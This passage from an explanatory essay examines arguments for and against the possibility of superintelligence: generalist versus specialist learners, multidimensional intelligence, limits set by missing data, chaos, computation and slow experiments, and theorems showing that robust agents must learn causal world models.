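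Goldblum and colleagues then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and fed the results to networks designed for images. These images had none of the spatial patterns that such networks use in photographs, but they could still prove limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of the networks' performance on new examples. They attribute this to a bias towards simple patterns, which they also found in language models, including untrained ones.

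These results are good evidence against the view that each subject needs its own kind of learner. They are less useful for deciding whether one trained system can do everything, because a developer could use the same method to train a thousand separate specialists. A network can also predict airline delays well and still do worse than a program designed for that task.

### When tasks compete

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialisation, based on limited resources. In biology, an organism suited to several environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. Companies that do a job badly lose customers to companies that do it well, and AI systems face the same pressure. A system with a fixed amount of energy also has less available for each task as the number of tasks grows.

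Learning one task can even make a system worse at another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Suppose a network has a single adjustable value, $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on the first task and $(w+1)^2$ on the second. If developers train it on the first task alone, $w$ settles at 1, and if they train it on the second alone, $w$ settles at −1. Either way, the error on the trained task is zero. If they train it on both, the total error is lowest at $w = 0$, where the network has an error of 1 on each task because the tasks need different values of $w$.

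The conflict disappears if the network has a second value and some way of telling the tasks apart, because each task can then have its own value. Some large models work this way, using only a subset of their adjustable values for each input. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that uniform sharing has limits. They doubt that a system asked both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry could match the best protein specialist, unless it develops specialised parts. They concede a lot with that exception, because a system with specialised parts is still one system to the person using it, and people's brains have specialised parts too.

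The argument from limited energy also assumes that tasks have little in common. Suppose ten kinds of weather forecast each take 10 units of effort to learn, and 8 of those units are spent learning the same groundwork about pressure, wind and moisture. Ten separate specialists would need 100 units. One system that learned the groundwork once would need 8 units plus 2 for each forecast, or 28 in all. It could use the other 72 to get better at all ten. A single system would have no such advantage if the tasks shared no groundwork, so Premise 2 depends on how much real tasks overlap.

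A specialist that devotes all 100 units to one forecast might still beat the generalist at it. But superintelligence means exceeding people, which a system can do without matching the best specialised machine. A general system could lose every game to the strongest chess program and still beat Carlsen. Trade-offs would defeat premise 2 only if they pulled a broad system below human level in most domains, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't show that they do.

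They argue that specialisation still matters as computing power grows. They accept the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge of a subject. But they distinguish knowledge of proteins from a focus on proteins. Designers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good folding system, while the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

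### More than one dimension

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and denies that "smarter than humans" means anything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he objects to ranking a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein on a single scale. He says nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks intelligence is made up of many abilities and that machines will exceed us in many of them, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with the industrial revolution, which after 200 years has produced machines that as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine that can beat an average person at every physical task.

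Intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow some comparisons. Suppose we rate a person out of 10 on memory, arithmetic and social judgement, and the scores are 4, 3 and 8. We can't rank a machine that scores 10, 10 and 2 above or below the person until we decide how much each ability matters. If the machine scores 10, 10 and 9, it is ahead on all three, so we can rank it higher without weighting them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence similarly requires superiority in virtually all domains, without combining them into a single score.

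There is also some evidence that abilities go together in people, but it doesn't follow that they do in machines. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten defends a general notion of physical strength by pointing out that different measures of it correlate. Psychologists find the same with mental tests, where people who do well on one kind tend to do well on others, and they call the shared factor *g*. These correlations describe how abilities vary among people, who all have much the same kind of brain. A machine with an excellent memory may not have good judgement, just as a pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can do little else.

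Kelly's stronger argument is therefore the one about trade-offs. He says that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, and that a mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably and none of them very well. That holds for a given budget and state of technology, but both can change. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera of the same age, but it takes better pictures than the consumer digital cameras of 1995 and calculates faster than the home computers of that year. A general-purpose device can thus outperform older specialised ones. People improve much more slowly than phones do, so a general machine could perform poorly by the standards of other machines and still overtake us.

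Kelly also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already at the maximum. In chess the evidence is clear, because programs play far better than Carlsen. In other domains, researchers have to measure how much room there is for improvement beyond human ability, because they can't infer it from the number of dimensions of intelligence or the trade-offs between them.

### Speed of adaptation

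Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* in place of general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. Testing performance directly would require an ever-growing list of tasks, and they think learning speed gives researchers a clearer target. With this measure, researchers also don't have to treat human ability as the natural goal.

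Measuring learning speed still requires a list of tasks, because researchers have to choose which ones to time, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Prior knowledge also affects speed. If one system learns Portuguese in ten hours and another takes fifty, the first may be the better learner, or it may already have known Spanish. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, which a simple measure of speed does not. Speed also doesn't measure how good the system eventually becomes, which matters more for whether it passes human level.

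They suggest two main ways to make a system adaptable. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it. The other is a world model that predicts a compact description of what will happen instead of every detail. A robot pouring tea needs to predict whether the cup will overflow, but can ignore how light will move on the surface. With such a model, the robot can try out actions in simulation and make a reasonable attempt at a task it has never practised.

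They prefer this to today's language models, which write text one small piece at a time and can drift further into error as they go. But a planner that chains predictions from a world model has the same problem unless it keeps checking the results and replanning.

The case for world models is close to premise 2. Goldfeder and colleagues value world models because knowledge of how the world works carries over to new tasks, which is the weaker form of the premise. They depart from the stronger form by rejecting a single model or architecture for everything and calling for a variety of models that work together, as different systems do in the brain. LeCun seems comfortable with the prospect of AI going beyond human ability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as acknowledging that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where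 humans are intelligent".

Suppose someone did build an adaptable system of this kind, and it took a week to master each new job but lost its old skills in the process. Each copy could be better than people at only one job at a time, but its developers could make a thousand copies and train each for a different job. Together the copies could exceed people across most of the economy, although none would be a general mind.

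## The case that the world limits what any learner can do

Premise 4 says that better models and better planning keep improving results beyond human performance in most domains that matter. Its critics think the world limits people more than their brains do. In some cases nobody recorded the facts people need. In others, small errors grow too quickly, the calculation is too long, or the experiment takes years. The critics think a cleverer learner would meet the same obstacles, whether it was one general mind or one of many specialists.

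An obstacle of this kind counts against premise 4 only if people have already come close to it. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but cars and trains are so much slower than light that this limit doesn't prevent us from building faster ones.

### Data that nobody collected

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the argument about missing data, which affect almost every survey. In July 2025, 67.1 per cent of households answered the US government's Current Population Survey, down from nearly 90 per cent a decade earlier. American election pollsters commonly get replies from fewer than 2 per cent of the people they approach.

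Suppose a college wants to know how many people who took a training course found work. It can trace 70 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of those have jobs. If nobody in the untraced 30 per cent found work, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If all of them did, it is 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72. In general, when a share $m$ of the outcomes is missing and the success rate among the rest is $r$,

$$r(1-m) \;\le\; \text{overall rate} \;\le\; r(1-m) + m$$

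The width of the range always equals $m$, the missing share. A course with ten times as many students would leave a range just as wide if the college still lost touch with 30 per cent of them. Without further assumptions, even a superintelligence could conclude from these figures only that the rate is between 0.42 and 0.72.

Narrowing the range takes a different kind of data or an added assumption. The college could assume that the untraced students did as well as the others, which gives exactly 0.60. Statisticians describe such data as *missing at random*. A weaker assumption, that the two groups' success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, gives a range of 0.57 to 0.63. Stronger assumptions give sharper answers but are less credible, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Here, students without jobs may be embarrassed to reply, so 0.60 could easily be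 too high.

When very few people respond to a poll, its estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about those who didn't. In polling from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, without assumptions, his support among everyone could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

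Questions about causes have the same structure, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Suppose half of all patients choose drug A and 80 per cent of them recover, while the other half choose drug B and 60 per cent recover. If everyone took A, between 40 and 90 per cent would recover, and if everyone took B, between 30 and 80 per cent would. Drug A could therefore be anywhere from 60 percentage points better than B to 40 points worse. Assigning the drugs at random would show which is better on average, but in real trials some patients drop out or stop taking the drug, which brings back some of the uncertainty.

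Someone left with a range also has to decide how to act on it, and there is no agreed best way. Suppose a rival course has a success rate of exactly 0.50. A cautious student compares the worst cases and picks the rival, because 0.50 is better than the college's worst case of 0.42. Another student compares the largest possible mistakes. Choosing the college's course could lower the chance of success by at most 0.08, if its true rate is 0.42, while choosing the rival could lower it by 0.22, if the college's true rate is 0.72. This student picks the college. Decision theorists call these rules *maximin* and *minimax regret*, and a faster computer couldn't show which is right.

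The best reply is that a capable machine could collect more data, for example by trying to contact the missing students. If it reached half of them and found that 40 per cent had jobs, the range would shrink to between 0.48 and 0.63. Dominitz and Manski themselves suggest following up people who don't respond to polls. A machine that could interview people cheaply and without tiring could do far more of this than pollsters do now, although some people would refuse to talk to any interviewer.

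Choosing assumptions also takes skill, and the mathematics gives no reason to think that people do it as well as possible. Dominitz and Manski treat this skill as central to intelligence. In their view, an intelligent reasoner works out which possibilities are realistic, without ruling out too many or too few. They doubt that AI systems built with current machine learning will surpass people at this, because published machine-learning methods usually assume that data are missing at random, and they found none that reported a range instead. This is better evidence of what programmers have chosen to build than of what a system could do, since the calculations above are easy to program. Dominitz and Manski also allow that AI might one day develop a better approach that nobody can currently imagine.

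They also object to the preference for simple explanations that Legg and Hutter built into their measure of intelligence, because they know of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more often true. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that many real datasets compress well is some evidence against this view. But a preference for simplicity isn't always a safe way to fill in missing data. For example, the assumption that the untraced students did as well as the others is very simple but may be false.

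### Errors that double

Sometimes the data exist but can never be precise enough. In a chaotic system, two states that are almost identical soon develop in completely different ways. If the error in a forecast doubles every $d$ days, the forecast stays useful for

$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{largest tolerable error}}{\text{initial error}}\right)$$

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, and that the forecast stays useful until its error is 100 times the initial measurement error. An error has to double about 6.6 times to grow a hundredfold, so $T$, the time the forecast stays useful, is about 10 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add only 5 days. A 20-day forecast would require measurements 100 times as accurate as the original ones.

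The outlook is worse if small errors double faster than large ones, because each improvement in the instruments then extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first tenfold improvement adds 5 days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on. The improvements would never add more than 10 days in total, however many there were.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) gives weather prediction as an example of a task that may leave machines little room to improve. She thought AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

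The formula assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere, though, and no forecaster has one. Part of the error in a real forecast comes from the model, and a better learner could reduce that part without new instruments. Many useful predictions also don't depend on the exact state of the system. For example, July in London will probably be warmer than January next year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day.

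Chaos also matters less when the learner can act on the system. A broom balanced upright on a hand is similarly unstable. If its tilt doubles every half second, someone who corrects it every two seconds lets each error grow sixteenfold and drops it. A machine that corrects it ten times a second lets errors grow by only 15 per cent between corrections, and it never has to predict where the broom will be a minute later. A planner that predicts, acts once and replans benefits in the same way. But this only works on systems the machine can control, and a storm is far too big for that.

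### Calculations that take too long

Even with good data and a stable system, the calculation may take too long. Suppose a planner finds an exact probability in a causal model with $N$ yes/no variables by checking all $2^N$ combinations of their values. At a billion combinations a second, this takes 13 days for 50 variables and about 37 years for 60. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more variables in the same time. Finding the right model by trying every possible one is even harder. Three variables allow 25 different causal diagrams without feedback loops, and ten allow more than four billion billion.

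Better methods can avoid much of this work, but not always. A causal planner has to calculate exact probabilities in a causal network, find the network that best fits the data, and work out a plan. Computer scientists have proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can solve every problem of any of these three kinds in a reasonable time.

A worst-case result means that any method will fail on some problems, but those may be nothing like the ones people want to solve. If 50 variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, a planner can work along the chain with about 200 multiplications instead of checking a million billion combinations. Real systems are rarely that tidy, but most things in them directly affect only a few others. Approximate answers are also often good enough. Chess programs beat Magnus Carlsen, for example, even though nobody has computed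 perfect play. Genewein and colleagues note that practical methods often perform well with far less computing power than the worst-case results suggest.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that searching through every option fails in almost every realistic domain, however much computing power is available. Progress has come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning which options to ignore. Machines could become much better than people at efficient search and still be unable to find perfect solutions.

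Some everyday problems are hard by design. A machine much cleverer than any person probably still couldn't read a well-encrypted message without the key. But even this limit depends on unproven conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. These refutations may be wrong, and even if one is correct, the puzzles could still take too long to solve in practice.

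### Experiments take time

A learner that can't settle a causal question from existing records can run experiments, and it may need only a few. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005, calculated how many experiments are needed in the worst case to find all the causal relations among $N$ variables. An experimenter who can set only one variable at a time needs $N - 1$. An experimenter who can set any number at once, each at random and independently of the others, needs about $\log_2 N + 1$. For 1,024 variables, that is 1,023 experiments in the first case and 11 in the second.

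The barometer shows why so few experiments are enough. Forcing the needle down shows that the needle has no effect on storms. It can't show whether storms affect the needle, because the finger overrides anything else that would move it. So for each pair of variables, the experimenter needs an experiment that sets one and leaves the other alone, then a second test that sets only the other or sets neither, to settle what the first left open.

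With eight variables, the experimenter can label each one with a different three-digit binary number, from 000 to 111. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second sets those whose second digit is 1, and the third sets those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment sets one and not the other. In a fourth round, the experimenter sets nothing and observes the variables to find which pairs are directly connected, so the whole procedure takes four rounds instead of seven.

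Often an experimenter can set a few variables at once but not hundreds. If the maximum is $k$, and $k$ is less than half of $N$, the number needed in the worst case is

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

With 1,024 variables and a maximum of 16, this comes to 63 + 128 = 191.

These results assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in the choice of subjects. They also assume that each experiment has enough subjects to remove all statistical doubt. Allowing for hidden causes might not require many more experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that $N$ experiments on single variables would still be enough, or about $2\log_2 N$ experiments on many variables at once, which is 20 for 1,024 variables. An experimenter who already knows some of the causal relationships may need fewer.

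Good design can't shorten each experiment. Suppose the variables are habits that may affect health, and each trial lasts ten years. Running 1,023 trials one after another would take more than ten thousand years, and running 11 would take 110. Because the binary labels fix every experiment in advance, researchers could run all 11 at once on different groups and finish in ten years, though volunteers would have to let a randomising device choose about 500 of their habits. No design could reveal the ten-year effects any sooner. Genewein and colleagues say the same limit applies to any system that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as a living body or an economy.

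Sometimes there is no experiment to run. As Dominitz and Manski point out, the Earth has had only one climate history, and several climate models fit it reasonably well but forecast different amounts of warming. Dominitz and Manski expect a solution to come from knowledge of how the climate works rather than from giving more data to a general-purpose learner.

Slow experiments weaken claims about speed more than they weaken premise 4. A machine that designed better trials and learned more from each could be far ahead of human researchers after thirty years, even if it was barely ahead after an afternoon.

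### Tools and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general argument on limits like these in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that human power comes more from technology than from brains. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. If ability depends on tools, a machine should be compared with a group of people who also have machines. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

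They expect few tasks to resemble chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. In many other areas, they think people are already close to the *irreducible error*, the error that remains because outcomes are partly random. If many events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, someone who always says 70 per cent will average 0.42 on the scale from Tetlock's forecasting tournament, where lower is better. Nobody can beat that without more information about the individual events. Someone who always says 60 per cent will average 0.44, so correcting an error of ten percentage points improves the score by only 0.02.

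Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams that use simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Tournaments and experiments can test both predictions.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their claim is about trained teams and the tools they use, not a biological limit. They added that the irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling makes elections easier to predict. A machine that found better data could do better than today's forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect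 human teams to use the same data and catch up.

Their essay also stresses that learning by trial and error in the real world can be slow and dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took more than twenty years because a mistake can kill someone. Testing new drugs and economic policies can also harm people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so a machine may have to learn it separately in each one. It can't remove these limits by improving its own design.

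Narayanan and Kapoor also use a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to show why AI spreads slowly in medicine. The company Epic sold the tool to hospitals. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool's clues included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The information needed to avoid this mistake was available, and a system with a good causal model would have recognised the prescription as a result of the diagnosis. The failure is more a reason to want a better learner than evidence of a limit on what one could do.

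The argument about tools works well against anyone who compares a machine with a person who has no tools. But taken too far, it makes the question impossible to answer. If people get credit for whatever their machines can do, no machine could ever pass them, even when the people contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human partners contribute almost nothing in chess, and that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they doubt that there are many domains where greater capability leads to much better results than people can get with ordinary tools.

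### How much room each task leaves

Grace agrees that people owe most of their power to what others have worked out. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine slightly cleverer than any person would not match an effort of that size on its own.

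Some work can't be shared this way. Grace imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve one at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Adding more people who can't solve a level 10 problem may not help. A machine only slightly better than the best mathematician could then solve problems that all of humanity could not.

The amount of headroom also varies between tasks. There is little in tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as reliably solving a Rubik's cube, or in improving products that already provide most of the value they could. If today's forks are 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, a machine that designs them twice as fast still can't make them twice as good. Grace expects much more headroom in tasks where the main delay is the time people spend thinking, and in tasks where people use badly suited methods. People can hold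 only a few digits in mind, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. As another example, Grace says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy.

Competitive tasks are harder to classify. A superhuman prosecutor would win many more cases against today's defence lawyers, but if the defence had an equally good machine, trials might turn out much as they do now. Machines would then have passed people at legal argument without anyone gaining much. "Keep paying off" in premise 4 can therefore mean either beating people at a task or producing better results overall. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that machines beat people. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance in the domains that will matter, but she regards the question as open.

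### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues list the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table gives examples of what each one rules out.

| Limit | What no machine could do |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Send signals faster than light, or store unlimited information in a finite space |
| Real time | Finish a slow experiment early when nobody can simulate it precisely enough |
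| Physical manipulation | Build things instantly, or arrange matter in every way that logic allows |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Predict or control everything from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Find fast, exact solutions to every hard problem, if the usual conjectures are true |
| Logic | Decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop running |

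Some of these limits, such as the speed of light, are far above anything a brain achieves. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. None of these obviously requires breaking a law of physics or logic. Whether a machine could cure ageing may depend on how many separate causes ageing has, how they interact, and how long it takes to see whether a treatment has worked.

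## What the theorems on agents and world models prove

If premise 1 is right, a machine could not cure ageing without first learning how the body works, including what causes what. But perhaps it could succeed without a model, by using a large number of rules that happen to work. Tests of existing systems can't settle this, because future systems might be different, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible system that meets its assumptions.

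Roger Conant and Ross Ashby attempted such a proof in 1970 with their "good regulator theorem". People often cite it as showing that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that an agent which makes its surroundings as predictable as possible responds to each situation in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treated that fixed response as a model, so even an agent that did the same thing in every situation would count as having one.

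The two newer theorems show what information an agent's choices must contain, given what the agent can do. The 2024 theorem covers agents that cope with changed conditions, and the 2025 theorem covers agents that reach many goals under fixed conditions.

### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision. Before deciding, it may see some of the variables in its environment. It then receives a score that depends on both the decision and the environment. The agent's *regret* is the best average score any agent could get minus its own.

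Someone then changes the environment. They might fix a variable at one value, shift it by a set amount, swap its values, or choose among such changes at random. The agent is told what the change was but gets no chance to practise. Telling the agent makes its task easier, which strengthens the theorem. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it must have any knowledge that coping with announced changes requires.

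Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides perfectly after every change of this kind, its decisions contain a complete causal model of everything that influences its score. Someone who knew the scoring rule and saw the agent's decision after each change could work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions contain an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

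The proof needs several assumptions. The best decision has to depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent that should do the same thing in all conditions doesn't need to know about them. The list of variables has to include every common cause, although the agent doesn't have to observe them all. The agent's decision also must not affect the variables that determine its score, which is true of diagnosing a patient but not of treating one.

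The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require certain numbers to balance exactly. For example, a variable might change how widely scores spread around their average without changing the average. The best decision would then be the same whatever value the variable took, so the agent could ignore it.

### Reading a cause from a choice

The barometer example from the first section shows how the proof works. Suppose a farm robot with no instruments decides each day whether to cover the hay. It scores 1 if it covers the hay and a storm comes, or if it leaves the hay uncovered and no storm comes, and 0 otherwise. A questioner wants to use only the robot's choices to find out how likely a storm is when somebody forces the barometer's needle down. The correct answer is 0.3.

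The questioner tells the robot that a randomising device will choose between two kinds of day. With probability $q$, somebody will force the needle down and the weather will take its course. Otherwise there will certainly be a storm. Nobody can order a storm, but the robot only has to choose as if somebody could. If $p$ is the chance of a storm with the needle forced down, covering the hay scores $qp + (1-q)$ on average and leaving it scores $q(1-p)$. The two are equal when

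$$q = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

A robot that makes perfect decisions covers the hay when $q$ is small and stops once $q$ passes 0.714. The questioner can calculate from that switching point that $p$ is 0.3. Forcing the needle up doesn't change the switching point, so the needle has no effect on storms. But holding the air pressure high lowers the chance of a storm to 0.1 and moves the switching point to 0.556, so pressure does affect storms.

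A robot that wrongly believed the needle caused storms would put $p$ at 0.8. It would cover the hay whenever somebody forced the needle down, and would average 0.3 on those days instead of 0.7, so it could not keep its regret low.

The full proof repeats this procedure for each variable. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the idea informally. To control its score under many disturbances, an agent must know how the score's direct causes work, then how their causes work, and so on back through everything that influences the score.

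Regret makes the switching point less precise. If the robot may fall short of the best score by 0.05, it could switch anywhere between 0.68 and 0.75, and the questioner could conclude only that $p$ is between 0.26 and 0.33. If it may fall short by 0.1, the range for $p$ is 0.22 to 0.36. In either case, the questioner couldn't detect a cause that changed the chance of a storm by one percentage point, and the robot wouldn't need to know about it.

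Planning means acting on the world, so the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment seems to exclude most of what premise 1 is about. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result holds without this assumption. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a related paper, gives a self-driving car as an example of an agent that affects its environment, since it takes up space in a lane and so changes how other people drive. Ceriscioli and Mohan also wrote a procedure for extracting the causal model from such an agent, and demonstrated it with single agents and with several agents in one environment.

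Coping with every possible change is still a condition that no person or machine meets. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. An agent may also do very well without a world model if conditions hardly change. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately. But Outeiral, Nissley and Deane reported in 2022 that such programs were not learning the physics of folding. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for broad competence than for excellence at one task, and a machine could surpass people at a single task without satisfying it.

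### What observation alone can't supply

The log of barometer readings could not show what causes what. The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues published in 2022, shows that this problem is typical. As Richens and Everitt describe the theorem, a learner may be able to get the correct answer to any question about which variables go together, but in almost all environments those answers are not enough to settle every question about interventions.

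The two theorems together show that an agent can almost never learn to cope with every change just by observing a single, undisturbed environment. To cope with every change, it needs enough information to answer all questions about interventions among the variables that influence its score. More observations of this kind or more computing power won't supply the missing information. If the agent can't act and doesn't already know the causes, it needs data from somebody else's interventions.

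A small amount of the right data can sometimes show which of two things causes the other, even without examples of correct answers. Suppose a program learns to diagnose flu from patients' temperatures, and its training records are consistent both with flu causing fever and with fever causing flu. It then receives temperatures, but no diagnoses, from a town where everyone has had a flu vaccine. If flu causes fever, the town should have fewer fevers, whereas if fever causes flu, vaccination would leave the number of fevers unchanged.

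The causal hierarchy theorem also applies to people, and scientists overcame the limit it sets by experimenting and reading about other people's experiments. A machine that learns from a library also has access to those reports, so it is better off than a learner with only a log of measurements.

### Many goals in one environment

In the 2025 theorem, the environment stays the same and the goal varies. Richens and colleagues assume a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. They also assume that the chance of an action leading from one state to another never changes, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. Finally, they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A robot that could fall downstairs and break beyond repair would violate this last assumption.

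A goal in this setting is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal depth, $n$. A goal may also offer alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. This goal has a depth of 3. The theorem covers any agent whose failure rate is at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$.

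The proof uses either-or goals in which the best choice depends on a single probability. Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it with probability $P$. A robot has to push it ten times, returning to the closed door after each attempt. It can satisfy its goal in one of two ways:

- turn left at the start, and have the door open at most $k$ times
- turn right at the start, and have the door open more than $k$ times.

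The robot can't change how likely the door is to stick. It can only bet on the more likely outcome, and its first turn shows which outcome it bet on.

If $P$ is 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. The best robot therefore turns right when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and turns left when $k$ is 3 or more. A questioner who raises $k$ one step at a time sees the switch at 3 and estimates $P$ as 0.3. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could instead switch at 2, because a bet with a 0.38 chance of winning is more than 60 per cent as good as one with a 0.62 chance. The estimate would then be 0.2 or 0.3, depending on where the robot switches.

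A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, because each push takes two steps, getting to the door and obtaining a result, and the robot's first turn adds one more. The questioner can recover the whole table of transition probabilities, which is a world model in the strict sense, by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. The method works for any agent that meets the assumptions, however its developers built it, and the questioner doesn't need to look inside it.

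Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals do not need such a model. Suppose two buttons each light a lamp with the same probability, and the goal is to light it at the next step. Pressing either button is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. An agent with immediate goals has to know which action is best, but not how good it is. The agent in the 2024 theorem also makes only one decision, but it has to make that decision well under many conditions, which requires much more knowledge.

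This result supports including the word "long" in premise 1. Even perfect performance on many short tasks does not show that a system has a world model.

### How accurate the model has to be

For an agent with goal depth $n$ and failure rate $\delta$, the difference between the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ and the true probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

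For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105. The table gives this limit for other values.

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0021 |

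An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model of its environment if its goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that achieves goals of depth 451 only 10 per cent as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model. Even that success rate takes a great deal of knowledge about the environment.

The limit is much less demanding for rare events. At a depth of 51, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 could be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability itself. The agent might treat the event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is, and still meet the standard, which would be a serious gap if the event were a brake failure. At a depth of 5,001, the error is at most about a fifth of the probability, so the agent can no longer treat the event as impossible.

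The formula also suggests roughly how much experience the agent needs. To be ten times as accurate, a model has to support goals about a hundred times as deep. A learner that estimates a probability of 0.5 by counting results needs about 23 attempts for a typical error of 0.105, and about 2,300 for a typical error of 0.0105. So an agent that learns only by counting needs roughly a hundred times as much experience to handle goals a hundred times as deep. The agent could need less if it knew that many transitions followed the same rule. For example, an agent that understood hinges would not have to learn about every door separately.

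Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered models fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000.

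Asking about deeper goals helped only up to a point. For agents trained on 500 steps, raising the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error from 0.157 to 0.155. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so these agents had tried each one about five times on average. The questioner was probably recovering the agents' beliefs quite well, but those beliefs were inaccurate.

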